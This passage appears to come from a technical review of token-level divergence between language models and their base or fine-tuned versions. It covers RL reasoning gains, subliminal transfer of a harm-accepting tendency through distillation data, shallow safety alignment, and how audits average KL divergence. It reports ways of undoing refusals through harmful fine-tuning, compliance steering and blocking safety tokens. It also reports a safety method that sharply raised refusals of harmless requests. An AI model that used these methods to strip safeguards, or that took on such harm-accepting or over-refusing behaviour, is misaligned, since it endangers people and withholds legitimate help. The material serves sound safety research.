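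A better control chooses positions by the same rule but varies the token written there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran one with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Where the two models' top tokens differed, the program wrote the trained model's top token, and elsewhere it sampled from the base model. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the accuracy gain (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 109 percent).

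All of these mixed responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. The team therefore tested the base model with only this first word forced. Another condition kept the forced opening and the rule for choosing positions, but used the base model's most likely token at those positions instead of sampling one at random.

| How the response was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
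| Base model after a forced "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the top tokens differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the top tokens differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The last 3.7 points of the mixture's gain depend on using the trained model's tokens at those positions. The opening word also matters, as it can for refusals, although extending it to "Alright, I" reduced accuracy from 13.2 to 11.6 percent. The 1.5-point difference between the second and third rows could be noise, since the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2 to 10.3 percent across runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effects of such interventions may overlap, so these differences are not separate shares of the gain.

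Forcing "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. The word is typical of the trained model, which wrote it about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. The rule inserted it at a certain kind of transition between a formula and a new heading, whether or not the reasoning there needed checking.

The swaps also changed far more of the text than the 4 percent they replaced. Mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The base model generated most of the additional text, but it was continuing from text that included the trained model's tokens.

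The mixture differed from the trained model in some other ways. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the trained model produced an average of 3.2 different openings (the first 300 characters), while the mixture produced 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. Sparse swaps can thus reproduce a model's average accuracy without reproducing the variety of its responses. An audit of only the swapped positions could miss a change in that variety.

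### One decisive token or many small effects

In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy changed gradually in either direction as the number of swaps grew, and the first few swaps had a measurable effect. Reproducing SimpleRL's gain of about 17 points took 38 changed tokens, an average of 0.45 points each. For DAPO, the average was 0.13 points. In the first section's change A, by contrast, a single token accounted for a 90-point drop in refusals.

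The team concludes that the gains are spread over multiple decision points. This is plausible, but the smooth curve does not establish it, because each point is an average over many responses. If every response had exactly one decisive token, placed randomly among its 38 changed tokens, about half of the responses would reach theirs within the first 19 changes, and average accuracy would still rise smoothly. To distinguish the two cases, the team would need to apply the first section's test for decisive tokens within individual responses.

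The limited number of swaps always goes to the earliest high-divergence positions, so the twentieth swap acts on text that 19 earlier swaps have changed. Its measured effect may depend on those changes, and the same token might have no effect if it were the only one swapped.

The base model's tokens were mostly reasonable in context and often looked interchangeable with the trained model's, yet inserting enough of them removed the trained model's advantage. Zhang and colleagues sorted 9,099 replacements from 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75 percent were ordinary wording changes, and another 12 percent changed how mathematics was formatted. Pause words such as "Wait", opening words and the prefix "Re" together made up less than 3 percent.

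Such small changes of wording could matter for two reasons. Words with the same meaning to a reader may still lead a model to continue differently, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found for opening sentences with similar meanings. Alternatively, a few of the replacements may cause the effect while most do nothing, which is plausible given about 240 replacements per successful response. The experiments show that the swapped tokens matter as a group, and therefore that divergence can locate important positions, but not that a typical high-divergence token is decisive.

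### Masking divergence tokens in training data

All of these swapping experiments measured success at mathematics. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used masking to study a behavior that matters for safety. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to put people at risk for a goal and the other less willing. In the ManagerBench test, the model acts as an agent running an operation and must choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Their main measure, *harm avoidance*, is the share of test scenarios in which the model avoids the harm. It was 25 percent for the harm-accepting version, 56 percent for the harm-avoiding version and 51 percent for the original model.

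Both versions then served as teachers, answering the same science and technology questions, which were unrelated to such choices. Tang and Yen trained smaller student models on only the correct answers. The students also took on part of their teacher's tendency. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was 59 percent after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 31 percent after training on the harm-accepting teacher's.

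To find out which tokens carried this difference, the researchers gave both teachers the same preceding text at every position of every answer. They counted a token as a divergence token if it was the top choice of the teacher that wrote it but not of the other teacher. This is slightly narrower than the usual definition. The teachers sampled their tokens, and a token that was not its writer's top choice does not count, even if the two teachers' top choices differ at that position. About 2 percent of tokens qualified, or roughly 11 per answer.

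New students then trained on the same answers with the divergence tokens masked, so they still saw these tokens as context for later ones but were not trained to predict them. As a control, other students trained with the same number of randomly chosen non-divergence tokens masked instead. The table shows the harm avoidance of both groups.

| Student | Masked positions | After harm-avoiding teacher | After harm-accepting teacher | Difference (points) |
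|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | none | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, masking the divergence tokens removed 64 percent of the difference for Granite and 28 percent for Qwen. Random masking did not reduce the difference much in Qwen and slightly increased it in Granite, so the loss of training signal alone does not explain the result. Accuracy on held-out questions did not change significantly. In Granite, the two students moved toward each other. In Qwen, almost all of the reduction came from the student of the harm-avoiding teacher.

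The result for Qwen is weaker than its percentage suggests. Tang and Yen repeated the unmasked training with two more random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the trained weights. Across the three unmasked runs, the two Qwen students differed by 27.7, 18.7 and 23.2 points, and the 19.6-point difference after masking lies within this range. For Granite, the three differences were 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7 points, all well above the 9.5 points after masking. The masked and unmasked students in the table share a seed, which should remove some of this variation, but repeating the masked training with other seeds would give a firmer answer for Qwen.

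On two tests of compliance with harmful requests, the students did not rank consistently by teacher. The masking result, which concerns choices between a goal and people's safety, may therefore not apply to refusals.

### What the divergence tokens look like

Someone inspecting these divergence tokens would probably not have guessed that they carried anything important. The 40 most frequent for each teacher were mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, and none was a word about harm or safety. The most frequent was "the" for the harm-avoiding teacher and a dollar sign, which opens a mathematical formula, for the harm-accepting teacher.

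The Gemini example in the first section also involved dollar signs, and there a large divergence affected only typesetting. The masking experiment masked all divergence tokens together, so it does not show that the dollar signs in particular passed on the teachers' tendency. But it suggests some caution about dismissing a set of high-divergence positions just because each one looks trivial, at least if another model will learn from the text.

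The same word could be a divergence token in one place and not in another, as in the reinforcement-learning comparison. "How" was a divergence token in 35 percent of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. A filter that removed particular words would therefore miss the pattern.

Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the difference in harm avoidance either. Tang and Yen had each of three untrained student models paraphrase the answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. In every combination, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often. This may be partly because some divergence tokens survived. After paraphrasing by Qwen2.5-7B, about 63 to 66 percent of the words from divergence positions were divergence tokens again, compared with 6 to 12 percent of words from random positions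 where the teachers had agreed.

### What remains after masking

Even with the divergence tokens masked, the difference between the two teachers' students stayed statistically significant for both Qwen and Granite. The mask covers only positions where the teachers' top tokens differ, so it misses other differences between them. Suppose that in some context one teacher writes "therefore" 60 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. Their top token is the same, so the position isn't masked, but over thousands of answers the students would see the word at different rates. The mask also misses positions where a teacher wrote something other than its top choice.

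Another experiment by Tang and Yen supports the idea that the tendency is present in the teachers' probabilities generally. The students wrote their own answers to the questions, and a teacher supplied only its probabilities for that text, so no student trained on words a teacher had written. Harm avoidance still differed by 7 points between the two Qwen students, which had different teachers, and by 9 points between the two Granite students, which also had different teachers.

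Small differences like these may matter more as the training data grow. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) masked the first token in each training example where a teacher differed from the base student. These tokens made up between 5.5 and 5.9 percent of those used for training. Masking them lowered the score for the transferred trait by 45 percent with 10,000 examples (from 2.0 to 1.1), but by only 16 percent with 60,000 (from 8.5 to 7.1). The remaining tokens could therefore transfer most of the trait once there were enough of them.

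Masking more of the text, with tokens selected differently, removed nearly all of a behavior in *TAME* (2026). The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. It ranked tokens by attribution, an estimate of how much each contributes to the misbehavior, rather than by divergence. Removing the top-ranked 40 percent of the training signal from a Llama model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 8.6 to 0.4 percent, while removing 40 percent at random left it at 8.0 percent. The selection therefore mattered, but the mask was also about twenty times as large as the one in *Imprinting*, so the two results do not show whether attribution finds the responsible tokens better than divergence does.

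## Where safety-relevant changes fall within a response

The swapping and masking experiments mostly chose tokens by how much the models differed there, regardless of where the tokens fell in the response. Safety-training researchers have often ordered the same kind of divergence values by position instead, to see whether two models differ more at the first token of a response than at the tenth or the hundredth.

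To do this, they collect many prompts with a response to each, run both models over the text, and average the per-token divergences at each position:

D(k) = (1/Nₖ) · Σᵢ dᵢ,ₖ

Here dᵢ,ₖ is the divergence at token k of response i, and Nₖ is the number of responses with at least k tokens. Plotting D(k) against k shows the mean divergence at each position instead of a single mean for the whole text.

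### The 2024 finding

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, with their base versions, which had not had safety training. They plotted the KL divergence at each token position over 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They called this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

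Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its own responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". The team then started the base models' responses with openings like these, let the models continue, and counted the harmful responses.

| Base model | No fixed opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
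| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

This is close to the first section's test for decisive tokens, applied to a short phrase. Without any fixed opening, the safety-trained models gave harmful responses to 0 and 2.1 percent of the requests, so a few words closed most of the gap.

The low divergence at later positions was measured on harmful answers that the safety-trained models would almost never generate. By the tenth token, both models have the beginning of such an answer in their context, so a low value means that the safety-trained model would continue it much as the base model would. The curves don't measure divergence within refusals, which may well fall too, since the base models usually completed a refusal once it had begun.

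### Why the first tokens change most

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data are one cause, because people who write example responses do not start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what follows one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a training-based explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on each correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal, which makes the magnitude 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", the same model might give "request" a probability of 0.95, which makes it only 0.05. Training therefore acts mainly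 on the tokens that start the refusal, because the base model can already finish it.

The paper proves a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response over another. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar imbalance.

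The proof assumes that, after some position, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. It then shows that the effect of the model's weights on the prediction there is at most C√(2ε), for some constant C. This effect never exceeds C/2 for any distribution, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.125, which means probabilities above 0.875. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities on 256 harmful requests with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, in both refusals and harmful answers, but did not come near 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language. The measurements therefore support the general tendency but do not meet the theorem's condition.

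This argument also applies outside safety, to any behavior whose opening tokens are unlikely under the model but whose later tokens are likely once the opening is given.

### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can undo safety training, and here too the first tokens change most. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six training steps. The KL divergence from the original model grew much more at early positions than at later ones. They measured this divergence on responses written by the fine-tuned model, so it reflects text that model produces.

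Harmless training data had a milder effect of the same kind. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open a helpful reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many training examples start directly with the answer, so the first tokens cause unusually large updates. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful responses to 22.1 percent after ten steps and 25.5 percent after more than 600.

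To test whether the early positions are responsible, the team changed the training objective so that a token's training signal weakens once the fine-tuned model gives that token much more probability than the original model did. This limit is strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The team also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (a *warm-up*). The table shows the rate of harmful responses with and without each measure.

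| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

With harmful examples, the limit clearly matters, and a weak limit on all tokens left the rate at 86.2 percent. With dialogue summaries, nearly all of the improvement came from the warm-up, so that result is little evidence for the role of the first five tokens. A strong limit on every token also kept the model safe, but it removed much of the benefit of fine-tuning. After training on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 2.1 percent with the strong limit on every token and 37.4 percent with it on only the first five.

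In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a measure that also accounts for the direction of change. At each token of the fine-tuning data, they computed the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the safe original and subtracted its KL divergence from a deliberately unsafe version. The difference rises as the model moves away from the safe version and toward the unsafe one. But it is zero when the model is equally far from both, so a large change of another kind can go unnoticed.

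The strongest shifts toward the unsafe model were again in the first few tokens, but some later positions, such as the seventh, also shifted markedly. The words there ranged from openly harmful ones, such as "crime", to innocuous-looking ones.

Li and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with the first five tokens of every response masked. Safety improved a little compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but performance on the intended task fell because the opening tokens of harmless examples also carry useful information. Qi and colleagues' limit on the same five positions had a larger effect, probably because masking only stops the model from learning those tokens. Training on the later tokens still changes the shared weights, which can alter the first-token probabilities. The limit weakens any update that would move the early distributions too far from the original.

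### Safety tokens as words

Another approach is to find the tokens that safety training makes more likely, regardless of their position. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful questions and ran its base model over the same text. For every token in the vocabulary, they subtracted the base model's probability from the instruct model's and averaged the difference over all positions and responses. They defined the 50 tokens with the largest averages as *safety tokens*. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

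Safety tokens are entries in a vocabulary, so a safety token is not necessarily decisive everywhere it appears. At the start of a response, the token "I" may determine whether the model refuses or complies, but twenty words later it may make no difference.

The team tested the list by changing the base model's scores for these tokens at every step of its responses. Raising the scores cut the rate of harmful responses from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5 percent. The same changes to 50 random tokens gave rates of 35.0 and 34.0 percent, so the listed tokens matter as a group. But raising the scores multiplied each listed token's odds against the unlisted tokens by about 148 at every step. A change that large can stop a model from writing much of anything useful, harmful or not. The test also doesn't show at which positions the tokens had their effect.

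*EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model on the predictions of a safer teacher, grouped by meaning the tokens where the two models differed. Three safety-relevant classes, labelled pivot, intent and risk, made up 29.0 percent of these tokens and 48.3 percent of the total KL divergence. On average, tokens in these classes diverged about 2.3 times as much as the others. Slightly more than half of the total still came from function words and other stylistic tokens, so a sum over all tokens would mix safety-relevant and stylistic divergence about equally.

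### The first token of a reasoning model

In a reasoning model, the first token opens the reasoning, and the reply may come hundreds of tokens later. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. For each token, they measured how strongly the model's hidden states pointed in directions associated with refusal, rather than measuring next-token probabilities.

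While the models read a harmful prompt, this refusal signal was partly similar in both kinds of model. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models, which widened the gap between the two kinds. The team expressed this widening as a percentage of the average size of the signals just before and at that token. Over 100 harmful prompts per pair, it was 189 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair. The effect seems real in all three pairs, but its size varies by a factor of about nine.

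Fixing the first token of the reasoning to a safety-related word, such as "Safety", reduced harmful responses from 37.4 to 4.5 percent for the Llama-based model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent for the smaller Qwen-based one. Phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better than a single token.

Without intervention, however, these models began the vast majority of their responses to harmful requests with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Replacing the first token with a word that the model would rarely choose can change the outcome, but the word that the model chooses itself is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. The first position can therefore look unchanged in such a model even if the refusal rate has changed.

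*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply at various depths in a response. Harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart from the hidden states at these tokens as the response went on. Low output divergence late in a harmful answer therefore does not show that the model's hidden states have stopped encoding the harm.

### Steering at every token

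Steering is a useful comparison because it changes a model without training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors derived from harmless data to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it either more compliant or more likely to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They measured KL divergence from the unsteered models on harmless instructions and on 125 harmful questions paired with harmful answers from a third model.

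In each case, the divergence was largest in the first few tokens, especially on the harmful text, and then levelled off. Compliance steering also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful responses to direct harmful requests from 2 to 38.5 percent. The exact effect on refusals is less certain because it depended heavily on the automatic judge. On another set of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 25 to 11 percent according to one judge and from 86 to 30 percent according to another.

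Compliance steering adds the same vector at every token, so its placement cannot explain the early peak. One possible explanation is that a response can plausibly open in many ways, so a little steering can shift a lot of probability at the start, whereas later tokens depend more on the words already written. Another is that steering undoes safety training that was concentrated at the start. The peak also appears on harmless text, which favors the first explanation, though both may be true.

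The curves also combine changes in safety with changes in format. JSON steering often makes the first token the start of a JSON structure, which would produce high divergence at that token even if the model refused just as often.

### Training that reaches later tokens

The concentration of safety-relevant changes in early tokens depends on the training method and is not inherent to safety. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, using examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Divergence from the base model then rose substantially at later tokens of harmful answers. When a response had already begun harmfully, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42–57 percent to 3–5 percent, depending on the length of the harmful beginning. General quality declined only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older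 model falling from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 nats with the baseline method and 9.0 with the staged method, which presents training examples in stages. These averages correspond to geometric-mean reductions in token probability by factors of about 27 and 8,100, so even the baseline had a substantial effect well past the opening. The values are log-ratios for the tokens in the text, not divergences between full distributions, and a few extreme tokens could account for much of either average.

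The most extensive change comes from a method for reasoning models in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The method first fine-tunes a model on 100 prompts to reason about safety in a fixed pattern: assess the request, identify the intent, justify a decision, refuse and redirect. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward explicit safety reasoning, harmless content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. The trained model's KL divergence from the original stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low throughout on general prompts.

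Behavior changed in the same direction. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. But refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4.7 to 47.7 percent. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3 percent and slightly lowered the safety scores.

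Positions with high divergence do not necessarily contribute to safety. A model that has learned to write a structured safety analysis will differ from the original in headings, transitions and phrasing throughout the response, which could be enough to keep the divergence curve high. Sun and colleagues would need an experiment that swaps tokens at different depths in the response to separate the differences that decide behavior from those of style.

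In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately concentrate the safety-relevant change at the start of the response. Their models first write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. In their KL analysis, training mainly affected this brief deliberation. Forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply in every case even before training, which suggests that, in this format, the decision determines whether the reply is safe.

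These results suggest that early concentration depends largely on how developers train for safety and where the decision falls in the response format. It is common because ordinary refusals are recognizable from their first words. It also occurs outside safety, as the steering curves on harmless text show. But the evidence comes from different models, texts and measures, and mostly from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it does not establish how far into a response the changes extend in the largest current models.

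### What an average at each position can hide

Position curves work well for refusals that begin at the first token, because the decisive tokens fall at the same positions. In other responses, their positions may vary. Suppose two models process 100 responses of 100 tokens each. The table compares three patterns of divergence, in nats. In the first two, each response has one token with a divergence of 2.65 and 99 tokens with a divergence of 0.001.

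| Pattern | Mean at token 1 | Mean at each later token | Mean over all tokens | Maximum at each later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large value always at token 1 | 2.65 | 0.001 | 0.0275 | 0.001 |
| Large value at a different token in each response | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 2.65 |
| Same small value at every token | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 |

When large divergences fall at different positions in different responses, the curve is flat, as it would be if every token had changed slightly, even though each response may contain one token that decides its outcome. A high, flat curve such as the one for SAVeR² could therefore reflect either case or a mixture. The maximum at each position distinguishes the two cases here, as would a plot of where each response's largest divergence falls.

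Another remedy is to count positions from an event instead of from the start. In Ma and colleagues' format, the length of the assessment varies, so the decision comes at a different position in each response. A program can find the decision line and average the divergence at that line, just before it and just after it. This is harder for free-form reasoning, where no label marks the turning point.

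Differences in response length can distort the curve too. Suppose 80 responses are 50 tokens long with a divergence of 0.02 at every token, and 20 are 500 tokens long with a divergence of 0.2 at every token. The mean is 0.056 up to token 50 and 0.2 from token 51 onward, because only the long responses remain. The curve appears to show divergence growing with depth, although it is constant within every response. Plotting a separate curve for each range of lengths avoids this.

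The effects of position and wording can also be hard to separate, since some words occur mainly at the start of a response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) splits each word's average divergence into the average expected from the positions where the word occurs and the remainder. If "I" averages 0.80 nats and its positions average 0.75, only 0.05 is specific to the word. If "however" averages 0.30 at positions that average 0.05, the remainder is 0.25, most of which a plot by position alone would miss. The analysis includes only tokens that occur at least 15 times in its 500 responses, so it cannot detect a word that decides a single response and appears nowhere else.

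## Means, medians and percentiles over tokens

People comparing dozens of models usually want one number for each model, not a curve over token positions. The mean, median and percentiles each provide one, but a few large divergences affect them very differently.

### How the mean dilutes a few large values

Suppose a text of T tokens contains k decisive tokens with a divergence of d each, and the other tokens have an average divergence of b. The mean is then

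kd/T + b(T − k)/T

The decisive tokens contribute kd/T to the mean, so their contribution halves when the text doubles in length. The table shows this for one token with a divergence of 2.65 nats, as in change A, and compares the results with llama.cpp's figures for compressed copies of Llama 3 8B.

| Response length | Contribution to the mean | Copies with a similar mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.0265 | about 4 bits |
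| 1,000 tokens | 0.00265 | between 8 and 6 bits |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.000265 | closer to the original than 8 bits |

The behavioral change could be the same in all three rows. The effect is a particular problem for reasoning models because their responses are long.

An engineer who accepts every model with a mean divergence below a limit m can miss up to mT/d tokens with a divergence of d in a response of T tokens. With a limit of 0.01 nats and a divergence of 2.65 nats, that is 3 tokens in a response of 1,000 and 37 in a response of 10,000.

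If the mean KL divergence is m, at most a fraction m/d of the tokens can have a divergence of d or more, because KL divergence is never negative. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the average total variation per token is at most √(m/2), which is 0.071 for a mean of 0.01. But a small mean does not ensure that the top tokens stay the same or that long responses stay similar, so the paper reports the tail of the KL divergence separately.

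*KVSculpt* (Jiang and Jin, 2026) reports divergence concentrated in a few tokens after compressing a model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them. In one of the harder texts, 5 of 128 tokens accounted for 82 percent of the total KL divergence. The mean was 0.117 nats per token and the maximum was 7.17. The five tokens therefore averaged about 2.5 nats, and the rest about 0.02. The large values tended to occur where the model was unsure, such as at the first token of a new clause. Jiang and Jin did not test whether these tokens were decisive.

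An experiment in *JuDi* suggests that dilution can reduce accuracy in practice. The method speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its tokens. If a drafted token differs from the large model's choice, the program still accepts it when the KL divergence between the models is low enough. A variant averaged the KL divergence over each line of reasoning and accepted or rejected the whole line. With about 13 drafted tokens accepted at a time, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 87.5 percent with the per-token rule and 85.6 percent with the average. With about 20 accepted, it was 83.1 and 78.6 percent. *JuDi* attributes the average's lower accuracy partly to dilution, but also notes that rejecting a whole line discards correct tokens and that lines vary in length. The experiment does not separate these causes.

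### Pooling tokens or averaging responses first

With G responses of lengths T₁, …, T_G, there are two ways to compute a mean:

- pooled mean = (sum of all per-token divergences) / (T₁ + … + T_G)
- per-response mean = (1/G) · (sum of the G responses' own means)

*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes the same choice for the training loss in reinforcement learning. A worked example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a 5-token response with a mean loss of 2.8 and a 10-token response with a mean loss of 1.9. The per-response mean is 2.35 and the pooled mean is 2.2. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that in training, this choice can make a model's answers longer or shorter regardless of whether they are correct. In a measurement, it determines how much short and long responses count.

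The per-response mean and the pooled mean can differ greatly when an audit includes refusals, which are often short. Suppose an audit covers 50 refusals of 50 tokens and 50 helpful answers of 1,000 tokens. Each refusal has a divergence of 2.65 nats at its first token, and every other token has a divergence of 0.001. The per-response mean is 0.0275 nats, while the pooled mean is only 0.0035, because refusals make up half of the responses but less than 5 percent of the tokens.

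Tests of compressed models commonly pool tokens from different prompts. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* averages over about 250,000 tokens from six kinds of prompt, including chats, code and long documents. The longest inputs have around 30,000 tokens, so a single input can supply about 12 percent of the tokens in the average. The published results give the mean divergence and the share of positions where the compressed and original models have the same top token, but no percentiles.

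A share of tokens also depends on whether it is computed over all tokens or averaged over responses. In *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the positions selected for their high JS divergence make up 9.74 percent of all tokens, and the paper cautions that this is not the same as the average share per response.

The pooled mean is the expected divergence of a token drawn at random from all responses. The per-response mean weights each response equally, which seems the better default when the outcome, such as refusal, is a property of the whole response. But it still dilutes a decisive token in a long response, and a harmless formatting change in a very short response can change it a lot.

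### What a percentile cannot register

In a text of T tokens, the p-th percentile is the value at rank pT/100, rounded up. Suppose k tokens have large divergences and the other T − k have divergences of at most b. As long as the rank is no higher than T − k, the percentile is at most b, however large the k values are. This is the case whenever

k/T ≤ (100 − p)/100

So the 99th percentile can miss any change confined to 1 percent of the tokens or less, and the median can miss a change to half of them. In a response of 1,000 tokens:

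- catching one decisive token takes a percentile above 99.9, which is the maximum
- catching ten takes a percentile above 99
- catching forty takes a percentile above 96

The 95th percentile misses all three cases, and the 99th detects only the last. In Jiang and Jin's text, the 95th percentile would be the seventh-largest of the 128 values, below all five large ones.

The percentile needed to detect a single large value also depends on response length. Such a value affects the 99th percentile only in responses shorter than 100 tokens. In the audit above, the 99th percentile within each refusal is 2.65. If the auditor pools the tokens first, even the 99.9th percentile is 0.001, because only 50 of the 52,500 tokens have a large divergence.

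Software can blur these boundaries by interpolating between neighboring values, as NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, does by default. For ten tokens at 2.65 and 990 at 0.001, NumPy gives a 99th percentile of 0.027 instead of 0.001. The ten large values raise the result slightly, but only because of the interpolation rule, and the increase would disappear if nine of the 1,000 tokens had large values instead of ten.

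The median is useful for measuring a broad shift because a few extreme positions cannot distort it. But the rounding errors mentioned in the first section can distort it when two models are nearly identical. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* compared a small Qwen model with two 8-bit copies in 16-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's official function returned negative values at 30.2 percent of the tokens for one copy and 12.3 percent for the other. With that many impossible values, low percentiles are meaningless and the median is doubtful, so the calculation needs higher precision.

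### The mean of the worst few percent

A *tail average* is the mean of the largest values, such as the top 1 or 5 percent. In finance, this is called conditional value at risk, and the percentile where the tail begins is called value at risk. *ESLM* (2025) uses both to select which tokens a model trains on, but it scores tokens by loss or entropy, not divergence.

If the tail contains m tokens, k decisive tokens with divergence d each contribute a total of kd/m to its average, if k is at most m. When the tail is the top 1 percent of tokens, this is a hundred times their contribution to the ordinary mean. The table compares the summaries for a 1,000-token response in which each decisive token has a divergence of 2.65 nats and every other token has a divergence of 0.001 nats.

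| Summary (nats) | 1 decisive token | 10 decisive tokens | 40 decisive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0036 | 0.027 | 0.107 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 95th percentile | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 99th percentile | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.65 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.001 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Mean of the top 5% | 0.054 | 0.53 | 2.12 |
| Mean of the top 1% | 0.27 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The percentiles jump from one level to the other, whereas the mean of the top 5 percent rises in all three cases. This mean would also rise if the decisive tokens had larger divergences, while the 95th percentile would stay at 0.001. However, once the decisive tokens fill the tail, adding more of them doesn't change the tail average, as the last row shows for 10 and 40.

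The next table gives the KL divergence of two compressed models at roughly 33,000 positions in Wikipedia articles. The reference was an 8-bit copy for the first model and the 16-bit original for the second.

| Summary (nats) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 6-bit | Qwen3.6-27B, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 95th percentile | 0.034 | 0.0045 |
| 99th percentile | 0.110 | 0.030 |
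| Maximum | 3.09 | 21.2 |

In the 6-bit model, the mean is more than twice the median. The maximum is about 300 times the mean but adds only about 0.0001 to it.

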